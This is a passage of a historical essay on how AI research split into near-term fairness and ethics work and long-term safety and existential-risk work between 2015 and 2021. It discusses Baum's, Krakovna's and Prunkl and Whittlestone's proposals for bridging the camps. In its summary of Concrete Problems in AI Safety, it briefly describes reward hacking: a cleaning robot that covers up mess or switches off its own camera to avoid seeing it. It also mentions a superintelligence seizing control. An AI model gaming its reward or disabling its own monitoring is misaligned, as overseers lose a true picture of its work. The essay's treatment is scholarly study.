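The best-known jibe came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In February 2015 an interviewer asked him about the risks of superintelligent machines. He replied that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, though he added that overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). He was explaining his own choice of research, but by March 2016 he was criticizing other people's worries too,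 telling a conference in San Francisco that worrying about killer robots today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. His short-term concern was that AI would take people's jobs.

Ng's comparison depends on the problem being both remote and impossible to work on yet. The long-term part of the research priorities document had argued that useful research on AI's long-term risks was already possible, and that nobody could be sure those risks were remote. Ng disputed this, and Baum notes that Ng thought the future too uncertain to plan for.

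People on the two sides were still appearing together. In December 2015, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a symposium on AI's effects on society. One panel discussed near-term impacts, another when general AI might arrive, and a third research priorities. The organisers were Weller, who had won one of the grants, and Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, who had both commented on the research priorities document. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), the speakers included Cynthia Dwork, a founder of the mathematical study of algorithmic fairness, and Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had long expected human-level AI. Ng also attended and repeated his overpopulation analogy, this time using Alpha Centauri as the location.

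Oren Etzioni tried to settle the matter by surveying fellows of the AAAI. He asked when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, and reported the results in September 2016 in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. Eighty of 193 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it to take longer, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that more than nine in ten respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

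Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. As Baum summarises the exchange, they argued that AI more than 25 years away could still deserve attention now. Etzioni had surveyed researchers about when superintelligence would come, but his title was about whether it would be a threat. Someone who expected it in 2045 and feared it would be catastrophic would have been part of his majority. His figures did not contradict Bostrom much, since the surveys Bostrom pooled had also pointed to a wait of decades. Etzioni had good evidence that leading researchers thought superintelligence was distant, but to show that it was not worth studying, he also needed evidence that research done decades in advance would be useless.

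Ng and Etzioni both led teams that built AI, and they objected to talk of superintelligence because they thought it gave a false picture of the technology, not on behalf of AI ethics. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied AI's social effects, made a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016. She wrote that the warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and she called this "hand-wringing" a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant discrimination: image software that mislabelled Black people, job advertisements that women were less likely to see, and programs that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime.

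Crawford's point was partly about who was worried. She suggested that rich white men might see a superintelligent predator as their greatest threat, while for people who faced prejudice, the threat had already arrived. Ng and Etzioni had said that the long-term danger was too far away to matter. Crawford could have agreed that superintelligence was possible and still objected that the public was hearing about the wrong victims. Her argument depends on the assumption that concern about one danger takes attention away from another, which she did not test in her article.

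Baum later grouped Ng, Etzioni and Crawford as "presentists", in contrast to the "futurists" who wanted attention on radically transformative AI. The "presentist" label accurately describes the timing of the three's concerns, but it groups Ng and Etzioni, who build AI, with Crawford, a critic of the industry.

### Washington's answer

The White House held a series of public workshops on AI in the spring and summer of 2016. One in Pittsburgh dealt with safety and control. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired another, AI Now, in New York on 7 July. Baum quotes an observer from the Future of Life Institute who found that many speakers put short-term concerns ahead of long-term ones about general AI.

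Crawford and Whittaker's *The AI Now Report* (2016) was subtitled *The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term*. Its four themes were health care, labour, inequality and ethics. Labour and ethics had also been on the 2015 short-term list, but Crawford and Whittaker focused much more on bias and on people who had no say in how AI was used on them. They recommended research on measuring the fairness of AI systems, and changes to computer-crime and copyright laws so that outsiders could legally test those systems. They used "near-term" to describe a field of study that could stand on its own, whereas "short-term" in the research priorities document had marked one half of an agenda.

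In October the administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

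The committee's dismissal let sceptics and worriers support the same policies, much as the open letter had let them support the same research. But its reasoning holds only if no useful precaution is specific to very capable machines. A government that expected such machines might want to track who had the computing power to build them, or start negotiating with other countries. Present concerns about privacy would not lead it to do either. The committee did not examine such options in any depth.

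The report also linked fairness and safety, the two subjects that later drifted apart. It observed that they raised related technical challenges, because in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to gather evidence that failures are unlikely. But a companion document from the same month, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, placed fairness under a strategy for ethical, legal and social questions, and verification, security and "long-term AI safety" under another. Because the plan divided research by subject and kept near and distant safety problems together, it came closer to the later boundary between ethics and safety than the 2015 document had.

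### New agendas and new conferences

Some safety researchers were meanwhile trying to get away from talk of the distant future. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues from Google, Berkeley and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems, and described five ways in which accidents could arise. Their running example was a cleaning robot:

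- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot covers the mess up or switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn that sweet wrappers are rubbish and a stray phone is not, without asking its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
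- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

The second of these had been on the long-term list as a danger of very capable systems, and now it appeared in a household appliance. Amodei and his colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In a later interview that Baum cites, Amodei said that the distinction was unnecessary because the problems mattered in both the near and the long term, and that people from both factions had praised the paper.

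*Concrete Problems* is good evidence that researchers could overcome the division by date, at least for engineering, but it kept a division by subject. Although it acknowledged that fairness, privacy, security and policy were important, it treated them as neighbouring fields because it defined an accident as a technical failure. A risk-scoring program that did exactly what its makers intended and still treated Black defendants worse would raise questions that most of the paper's five headings did not address. A safety researcher could now work entirely on existing systems and still have little to do with AI ethics.

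The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The conference produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. The Asilomar principles are grouped under three headings, "Research Issues", "Ethics and Values" and "Longer-term Issues". The last heading covers five principles, including planning for catastrophic risks, strict controls on self-improving systems, and a requirement that superintelligence serve all of humanity.

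The 23 principles kept a separate section for the distant future, as the 2015 research priorities document had, but sorted topics differently. Designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values, a long-term technical topic in 2015, now came under "Ethics and Values", next to privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The principle that superintelligence should benefit everyone put a social question in the long-term section, which had none in 2015. None of the principles mentions discrimination by algorithms, although by then it had been in the news for months.

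Researchers on that subject were setting up their own venue. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, later called FAccT, met in New York in February 2018. It grew out of a workshop series that Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had started at NIPS. *Gender Shades*, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru at the first conference, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not depend on any forecast about future AI, and nothing in it resembled a topic from the 2015 lists.

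The same month, the AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery launched another conference in New Orleans, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), with a much wider range. Its four programme chairs were Francesca Rossi, who had won one of the 2015 grants; the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; the economist Jason Furman; and the legal scholar Gary Marchant. The conference followed several years of AAAI workshops where safety researchers regularly spoke. In 2016, for example, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a way of making powerful systems pursue their goals less single-mindedly. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists her paper among its results.

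By early 2018 there were two conferences on "ethics" or "fairness", and only one of them had developed separately from the long-term community. A separate conference shows that a field has enough people to fill one, but not that they avoid people outside the field. Researchers only tried to measure that later, in studies of co-authorship.

### How much the document had to do with it

Safety researchers read and used the research priorities document. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opened the technical summary of a $250,000 project with the document's call for research on systems that learn with human-like breadth. *Concrete Problems* cites the document as an earlier set of priorities that covered accidents more briefly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a safety agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, presented many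 of its research directions as approaches to the document's broader priorities. Critch and Krueger also connected the document's short-term section on law and ethics to problems they wanted to solve with AI systems that serve several parties at once. Their use of a short-term section in research on existential risk suggests that the two lists had not completely separated the subjects.

Citations of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* show that people knew the document, but they are weak evidence that it changed what anyone did. For example, the document cites half a dozen technical reports from Fallenstein's institute, on topics such as self-modifying agents and value learning, and some of its long-term list came from the institute's existing programme. Fallenstein cited the document in return partly to show that established scientists now endorsed the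 work.

Similar headings are weaker evidence still, because they use ordinary words that the AAAI panel had already used in 2009. This applies to the NIPS panel on "near-term" impacts, the subtitle of the AI Now report and the "Longer-term Issues" of 2017, though all three look like traces of the 2015 scheme. It also applies to *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay published in June 2015 by Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. A better test is the 2015 document's most unusual choice, which was to use its four technical headings twice. Neither *Concrete Problems* nor the Asilomar principles did this. Except at Asilomar, where the same institute ran the meeting, the later organisers seem to have shared a vocabulary with Russell, Dewey and Tegmark without adopting their structure.

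The connections between people are much firmer. Tegmark's institute awarded the grants. Dewey helped administer the competition and then went to work for its second funder. Russell won $342,727, the largest sum for any single research project. In January, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had thanked Dietterich, Parkes, Roff, Rossi and Selman for their comments, and all five won grants in July. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of whom were involved in the competition. Christiano and Steinhardt had grants, and Amodei sat on the review panel. GiveWell disclosed several friendships and former jobs that connected the funders' staff with applicants.

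With so few people working in the field, some overlap was unavoidable, and much of the money went to short-term projects anyway. Four of the five commentators who won grants were doing work that counts as short-term by the rule above. Still, the overlap shows how the document could have had an effect. Researchers could see from it what the institute wanted to fund, and it helped bring in the funds. Musk said the number of leading AI researchers who signed the open letter had moved him to give. There are signs that the letter affected public funding too. According to Open Philanthropy, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, the American research funder, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to put similar language into a call for proposals.

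If the document helped provoke the other camp, it most plausibly did so mainly by helping the long-term cause become respectable and well funded. When Crawford complained of millions of dollars and a multitude of conferences, the San Juan meeting and Musk's grants were among the obvious examples. She named Musk and Bostrom, though, and was annoyed by the money and publicity going to fears of superintelligence. Sorting topics into two groups would have contributed hardly anything to her complaint, since a list with a single heading would have attracted the same donor.

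The age of the fairness literature is the strongest evidence against a large effect. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) proposed a formal definition of fairness that requires a program to treat similar people similarly. Barocas and Hardt held their first workshop in December 2014, a few weeks before San Juan. The community that later attended FAccT was already meeting when Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote their lists, so the lists cannot have created it.

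What enlarged that community was a series of cases, above all one about criminal risk scores. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the program had wrongly rated 45% of Black people as higher risk, against 23% of white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both claims could be true, and in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) Alexandra Chouldechova showed why. For any group,

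false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% for both groups, but 50% of one group reoffend and 40% of the other. The false positive rates are then about 43% and 29%. A program that is equally reliable for both groups in the company's sense must have a higher false positive rate in the group that reoffends more, unless it misses a larger share of that group's reoffenders or predicts perfectly.

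This result gave researchers their own precise problem of which kind of equality to give up and who should decide. They reached it from court records and statistics, without having to take a position on superintelligence, and it would be difficult to trace any step of the argument to the 2015 document. At most, the document could have included this field, which might have given the two groups a shared agenda and some shared grants.

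The Future of Life Institute itself sometimes claimed too much influence. In its annual report, it listed the first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics among the results of the San Juan conference, the letters and the grants. But the workshop's organisers had called for papers in 2014, before the San Juan conference, and the workshop took place in Texas in the last week of January 2015, about three weeks after it. The printed research priorities document cites two papers from the workshop.

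The authors repeatedly insisted on continuity, which counts against the idea that they meant to divide anyone, and the mixed list of grants suggests that the institute took the point seriously. The two headings could still have divided researchers. A busy reader could easily remember them and forget the paragraphs that joined them, and those paragraphs joined only the technical topics. To show that this happened, a historian would need statements from researchers that they had chosen a side, or a grant, because of the headings. The public quarrels of 2015 and 2016 contain no such statement.

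Baum was well placed to notice one because he held a $100,000 grant from the programme to study how people might build superintelligence. Soon afterwards, he wrote the first detailed account of the two factions. He attributed their new prominence to the success of deep learning, *Superintelligence*, celebrities' public comments and related campaigning. For the campaigning, he cited the Future of Life Institute's activities in general. He did not cite the research priorities document.

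## 2018–2019: the first proposals for reconciliation

In October 2016, a few months after Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people did not have to choose between near and distant dangers, because some actions would reduce both. He had finished a full paper on the subject by May 2017, and *AI & Society* published it in November 2018. Two shorter arguments for cooperation came out around the same time. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, asked whether the two kinds of work compete for resources. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each group of researchers has its own reasons to take the other's work seriously.

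All three proposals came at least partly from people on the long-term side. Baum studied global catastrophic risks, Krakovna had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and ÓhÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### What Baum thought each side wanted

According to Baum, the futurists' core claim is that attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term, while the presentists' is that it should go to AI that exists or is coming soon. He acknowledged that some experts accept both claims, which conflict only if there is not enough attention for both.

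He found two different motives among futurists. Some want to build machines that can think across as many domains as people can, and accept that the work may have little practical use for years. Others start from ethics. They reason that if all lives matter equally, future lives matter as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them. Anything that could change the course of civilization therefore deserves attention, even if it is unlikely or centuries away. Future AI interests these futurists only because it might have that effect, so it competes for their attention with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all with today's AI.

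Baum found it ironic that the belief that everyone counts equally underlies objections to racial bias in criminal sentencing but also leads some futurists to pass over that bias as a minor matter. The futurists' argument also needs the practical premise that people today can foresee the far future well enough to improve it. Ng in effect denied that premise with his remark about Mars.

Baum described most presentists as researchers who like to work on real systems and test their ideas. He attributed this preference partly to how scientists judge one another. The National Science Foundation assesses grant proposals on both intellectual merit and broader impacts, but researchers often treat the impacts as less important. They therefore tend to rate speculation about superintelligence poorly, however much is at stake, because nobody can test it.

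Baum thought that presentists who care about social effects begin with the AI they know and move on to the problems it causes. This may be true of an engineer such as Ng, but it is doubtful for people who study discrimination. Krakovna described a person who chooses to work on algorithmic bias because they care most about social justice. Such a person has gone from a moral concern to AI, as Baum's ethical futurists have.

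### Intellectualists and societalists

Baum observed that both factions include people who care mainly about AI itself and people who care mainly about its effects on society. He proposed making this the important division, between "intellectualists", who believe AI should be developed for its own sake, and "societalists", who believe it should be developed for its effects on society. The examples in this table show that each of these groups includes people from both factions.

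| | Existing and near-term AI | Radically transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Intellectualist** | Improving image recognition because it is an interesting problem | Building a general intelligence as a scientific achievement |
| **Societalist** | Removing racial bias from criminal risk scores | Preventing a superintelligence from taking control |

To show what the change would mean, Baum rewrote a paragraph of Crawford's article. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", or celebrating AI as a scientific feat without considering its consequences. It distracts from problems including discrimination, unsafe cars and medical products, weapons, and possibly a threat to human existence.

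The new opponents are harder to find than the old ones. In August 2016, Baum interviewed Dario Amodei about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for a Future of Life Institute podcast, published as Ariel Conn's *Transcript* (2016). Amodei said he had never met anyone who thought that nobody should work on safety, fairness or the economic effects of AI. Baum suggested that the greater obstacle might be researchers who simply ignored such questions. When he raised them as an engineer, his colleagues told him that was nice and that he should get back to work. Such people would offer little resistance, but they would also not give the two camps a common enemy to unite against.

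The scheme also leaves out the profit motive. Neither claim describes a company that develops AI to sell it, although such companies employed many of the leading researchers. Baum would have put a critic of the industry in the same faction as a safety researcher employed by a technology company, even though the critic might distrust the researcher and have no objection to scientific curiosity.

### Three things to do together

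Baum named three activities that societalists of both kinds could support: changing the norms of the AI field, doing technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and making policy.

He wanted it to become the norm for AI researchers to aim at benefiting society. Amodei was less demanding, telling Baum that research depends on specialization and that he would not mind if a large fraction of the field left social effects to others, as long as enough people were working on them.

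Baum's case for reconciliation is strongest for technical research. In his 2016 column, he compared a military drone that kills civilians as well as terrorists with a superintelligence that is supposed to work on the stock market but physically attacks people. Both would cause harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and engineers did not yet know how to prevent such side effects reliably.

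Conn's podcast contains a better example, because it really happened. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, a case of discrimination that Crawford also cited. Amodei explained it partly as distributional shift, one of the five problems in his paper *Concrete Problems*. The software had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and it should have detected that the new images differed from its training data. A researcher in AI ethics would also ask other questions, such as why nobody at the company had noticed the gap in the data, but the two fields were studying the same technical failure. Even Etzioni praised *Concrete Problems*, saying that the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei thought that critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to how vague the long-term worry was, and that they changed their minds once someone had turned it into problems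 researchers could work on.

Baum's own paper gives a reason to doubt that such research will always carry over. He reports that many people trying to build general AI accept what Ben Goertzel calls the core hypothesis of their field, that creating a broadly intelligent system is fundamentally different from creating a narrow one. If that is right, methods for making narrow systems safe may be of little use for later, general ones, and the two sides have less technical research to share. Baum mentions the hypothesis only to explain what motivates futurists. Amodei hoped that problems he could test in 2016 would shed light on later ones, and he has proved at least partly right, since the general-purpose systems of the 2020s grew out of the same deep learning as the narrow systems he was studying.

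Baum expected policy work on present problems to build skills that governments would need later. Legal scholars were already learning how AI worked in order to write about drones and self-driving cars. He also wanted more AI experts in permanent government posts, though high salaries in industry made them hard to recruit. He favoured laws general enough to survive changes in technology, such as a rule that designers must choose whichever AI design is more beneficial to society. Presentists and futurists could both support such a rule because it leaves "beneficial" undefined, but they would still disagree about what the word meant when the rule had to be applied.

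### Whether both sides give up as much

Baum advised societalists to emphasize near-term AI in practice. AI researchers and policymakers already cared about discrimination, weapons and car safety, so they would be easier to win over with those subjects than with superintelligence.

Baum thought that futurists would gain from this in two ways. Today's long-term AI will one day be near-term, and researchers used to considering the effects of their work would still be doing so when it arrived. Some of them might also start to think about ethics more generally and come to care about future generations, as many futurists had. To show that norms can last, he pointed to the norms against slavery, racism and sexism. But whole societies built up those norms over generations, so they are little evidence that a professional norm would hold in a young industry under commercial pressure. If transformative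 AI came quickly, it might also arrive before the new norms had spread.

Futurists seem at first sight to give up more, because they would put time and credibility into issues that many of them consider minor, while presentists would carry on with work they already favoured and gain some allies. But presentists would have to stop describing long-term concern as a distraction, and in Baum's version of Crawford's paragraph they would endorse the statement that AI might threaten humanity's existence. That might be a small concession for Etzioni or Ng, who thought the worry premature, but it was a larger one for Crawford, because Baum was asking her to drop her main objection without having shown that it was wrong.

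Baum also said openly that he hoped near-term work would produce new futurists. A researcher on discrimination might reasonably feel that he valued her subject as a way to recruit people to a different cause.

### Reasons to use each other's work

The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* invited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh to write their article and published it in its first issue in January 2019. Their argument gives each of the two groups a selfish reason to pay attention to the other. It requires less agreement than Baum's because the groups don't have to share a motive or join a new faction.

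Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that people who care about the long term should look at the short term because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect what happens later. This argument depends on early choices being hard to undo. Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) describes a good example of such a research direction. Amodei's group at OpenAI had asked people to watch pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and say which was better. The researchers then trained a model to predict those judgements, so that the system needed to consult a person only when it was most uncertain. The method solved an immediate problem, since programmers can often recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it. Developers later used the same basic idea to train chatbots, so this small piece of research from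 2017 became important to the behaviour of far more capable systems.

Policies can last in a similar way. Suppose regulators win the right to inspect the software that employers use to screen job applicants. When much more capable systems appear, the regulators will already have inspectors, legal precedents and working relationships with companies, so it will be easier to extend the right than to create it from nothing. Collaborations are similarly valuable because people who have worked together on one problem can start on the next without first establishing trust.

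However, two people can support the same policy for different reasons and disagree about its details. In the invented case, someone interested mainly in precedent might accept weak protection for job applicants in exchange for broad powers of inspection, while someone who wanted to help the applicants would not. Long-termists have a good reason to take an interest in short-term policy, but others may not welcome their influence on it.

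In return, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh offered short-termists the long-termists' work on forecasting and planning for contingencies. This work is useful mainly to people whose decisions will stay in force for a long time, such as legislators. A city drawing up rules for face recognition, for example, would benefit from considering what the technology might be able to do in five or ten years. But a forecast of when machines will surpass people would do little to help someone whose loan application a program has wrongly rejected.

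The exchange is therefore uneven, since long-termists learn that short-term work might decide the outcomes they care about most, while short-termists learn of a useful supplement to what they already do. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote of two "seemingly separate communities of researchers" and said it was a mistake to see the communities' issues as disconnected. Their argument is about the issues, which may well be connected even if the researchers seldom speak to one another.

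### Money, attention and people

Krakovna began with a complaint she kept hearing, that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from a real present-day problem. To make the complaint more precise, she asked which resources the two kinds of work might be competing for, and considered media attention, funding and talent in turn.

Media attention was the only area where she saw a real conflict, and she was willing to give it up. She wrote that most articles about advanced AI were alarmist pieces about the Terminator, and that this caricature had led some AI researchers to dismiss the risks. She would have been very happy for the media to stop writing about superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. This goes further than Baum's advice, but she couldn't make it happen, since editors choose their own stories. It might also have hurt her own side, because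 although researchers can work without publicity, a government is unlikely to take costly precautions against a danger that voters have never heard of.

She described funding as "more like two growing pies that don't overlap very much." Much of the money for advanced AI safety came from Musk and Open Philanthropy, who were unlikely to fund safety work that didn't help with advanced systems. If they had not funded long-term research, the money would not have gone to research on bias. Baum's account of futurists supports her view, because a donor who cares about the far future and loses interest in AI will probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war instead.

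Krakovna added that the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme had also paid for work on current issues. It had, which shows the institute's goodwill, but the example fits her argument poorly. Applicants had asked for far more money than the programme had, so every grant for one kind of work left less for the other. Her argument works for donors with fixed interests, but it does not cover funders open to both kinds of work, which include many public research agencies and universities.

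She thought talent was not a problem either, because the two fields tended to attract different people and so few had moved into advanced AI safety that the "brain drain" had been negligible so far. It could still grow as the field did. According to Kaufman's notes, Amodei described a shortage that her argument does not account for. Machine learning had many more promising directions than people to pursue them, so the work that got done depended heavily on what researchers happened to find interesting. He expected safety work to attract too little effort because much of its benefit would come later. When skilled people are that scarce, a researcher who chooses one problem leaves another undone, whether or not that researcher would ever have considered working on bias.

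Krakovna's point about motives is also in some tension with her hope that the two groups would be "natural allies". If they seldom compete because they draw on different people and donors, they also have fewer occasions to meet. She did name some research that both could use: interpretability (the study of how a system arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail).

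### A budget of 100 units

All three proposals identify interests that the two sides share. But people with shared interests can still disagree about what to fund first from a fixed budget.

A foundation has 100 units of money to spend on two projects. One would develop interpretability tools, which could expose unfair decisions now and help people check very capable systems later. The other would audit the software that public agencies use to decide who receives benefits, and would do nothing to reduce long-term risk. Each unit spent on audits earns 5 points for reducing present harm. Each unit spent on tools earns 3 points for reducing long-term risk, plus some points for reducing present harm. The foundation has two advisers, a presentist who wants to maximize present points and a futurist who wants to maximize long-term points.

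| Present points per unit spent on tools | Presentist's choice | Futurist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 on tools: 600 present, 300 long-term | 100 on tools: 600 present, 300 long-term |
| 2 | 100 on audits: 500 present, 0 long-term | 100 on tools: 200 present, 300 long-term |
| 8 for the first 30 units, then 2 | 30 on tools, 70 on audits: 590 present, 90 long-term | 100 on tools: 380 present, 300 long-term |

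If tools earn 6 present points per unit, the advisers want the same thing despite their different aims. If tools earn only 2, the advisers want opposite things, even though tools still help with both aims. Every unit that the foundation moves from audits to tools then loses 3 present points and gains 3 long-term ones, and no fact about AI can settle whether that is a good trade. In the last case, the early money for tools does the most good, as often happens with neglected research, so the advisers agree about the first 30 units and disagree about the other 70.

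Now suppose tools earn 2 present points per unit and each adviser controls 50 units that the other cannot spend. The presentist buys audits and earns 250 present points. The futurist buys tools, which earn 150 long-term points and another 100 present points. The presentist has no reason to resent the futurist's spending, because she has gained from money she could never have spent on audits. Krakovna described this situation with her two pies.

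Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) gives a reason to be wary of claims that the same work is best for both short-term and long-term AI risks. Lewis imagines an opera lover who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts and then, on meeting someone who cares about human welfare, argues that it is the best way to promote that too. What is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, so the listener may suspect that he started from his love of opera. A safety researcher who concludes that her own project is also the best remedy for biased software deserves the same suspicion, though the project may still do some good for both purposes.

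Baum wrote that opportunities where the two sides' interests align "require no compromise or other sacrifice". That is true when tools yield 6 present points per unit, but when they yield 2, a presentist who agrees to spend the whole budget on them gives up 300 points that audits would have yielded. Baum and Krakovna each named research that would serve both aims, but neither estimated how much good it would do per dollar compared with work that serves only one.

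## 2019–2021: taking the distinction apart

Baum, Krakovna, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh all accepted that AI research had a near-term side and a long-term side, and looked for ways to connect the two. Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence questioned the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, which they presented at the AIES conference in February 2020. They argued that people who used the labels conflated several disagreements and so misjudged what others believed. They did not deny that researchers had different priorities, or that some of the differences were deep.

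### One pair of labels, four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone collected definitions from other writers and sorted them by the property each relied on. Some writers had defined "near-term" by one property and "long-term" by another. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, for example, Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as the ones society is "grappling with today". He defined long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Some problems, such as convincing fake video, meet both definitions because society already has them and better AI would make them much worse.

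Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh mixed date with certainty, describing immediate challenges as fairly clear and longer-term ones as less certain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), the legal scholars Parson, Re and colleagues identified one cluster of research by its date (existing and imminent applications) and the other by its stakes (the existential risks of extreme advances). Baum's 2018 paper was more consistent, using the type of AI to define both categories.

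Prunkl and Whittlestone drew four dimensions from these definitions. "Capabilities" is how advanced the AI is. "Impacts" is how far in the future its effects on society lie. "Certainty" is how well people understand an issue rather than speculate about it. "Extremity" is whether a researcher looks at effects of every size or prioritizes very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. A system can be far more advanced than existing ones without matching people at everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argued in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that such a system could still have very large effects, and they proposed three levels of transformation to replace the single threshold of human-level AI. Effects on society can arrive next year, in a decade or in a century. Some claims about AI rest on measured error rates and others on conjecture, and a harm may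 affect a few people or everyone alive.

Even a crude split of each of the four dimensions in half gives 16 combinations, and the usual labels describe only two of them. Some of the other 14 are rare, because studying the most extreme effects usually requires accepting more speculation. But an issue in one of the less rare combinations has no label of its own, so people will tend to file it under whichever existing label fits its most obvious feature.

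Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that capabilities and impacts both concern time, while certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing one problem over another. Open Philanthropy, for instance, expressed a preference for extremity when it said it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Ng's remark about Mars expressed a preference for problems that people understand well enough to work on. The most extreme dangers tend to be the least certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension might be a central cause of the divide.

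Their claim about time is not quite right for capabilities. A capability scale ranks systems by what they can do, and turning that ranking into dates requires a forecast. If progress speeds up, very capable systems will arrive sooner, but their place on the scale will not change. Readers who took the 2015 document's headings as dates were therefore adding their own forecast.

"Impacts" also combines when an effect starts with how long it lasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed these separately before they reduced their list to four dimensions. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accepted the four dimensions but treated duration as a separate question again, asking how long the consequences of near-term problems would last. Separating the two matters because people may have to act now or never on an effect that begins now and lasts for centuries, but they can leave an effect that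 begins in a century to their descendants, unless preparing for it takes that long.

Prunkl and Whittlestone then looked at the beliefs behind people's motives. Some are moral, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or more to the worst-off than to everyone else. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will progress, how much harm a loss of privacy does, and whether anyone can usefully influence events decades ahead. They thought unexamined beliefs like these had led Etzioni to answer Bostrom with a survey about dates.

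They also wrote that a person who gives priority to the worst-off is likely to work on social justice, whatever she thinks about certainty and extremity. This doesn't seem to follow, because she might believe that the worst-off people would be those living under a dictatorship that AI had made permanent, and spend her career trying to prevent one. Her moral belief leads her to work on present injustice only if she also has certain factual beliefs about who is in most danger and whom she can help.

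They made the modest recommendation that researchers say whether they mean immediate or lasting effects, and current or much more advanced AI. They also recommended that researchers state the assumptions behind their priorities and find out why other people's priorities differ, and suggested that conferences and journals could give them opportunities to discuss this.

### Lasting effects of present systems

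Prunkl and Whittlestone placed research groups on a plot with capabilities on the horizontal axis and impacts on the vertical axis. They put AI Now, by then an institute at New York University, in the bottom left corner, which covers the immediate effects of current systems. They placed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI along the top because it studied the long-term effects of systems at every level of capability. Most of their own work went in the upper left, which covers the medium-to-long-term effects of current and slightly more capable AI.

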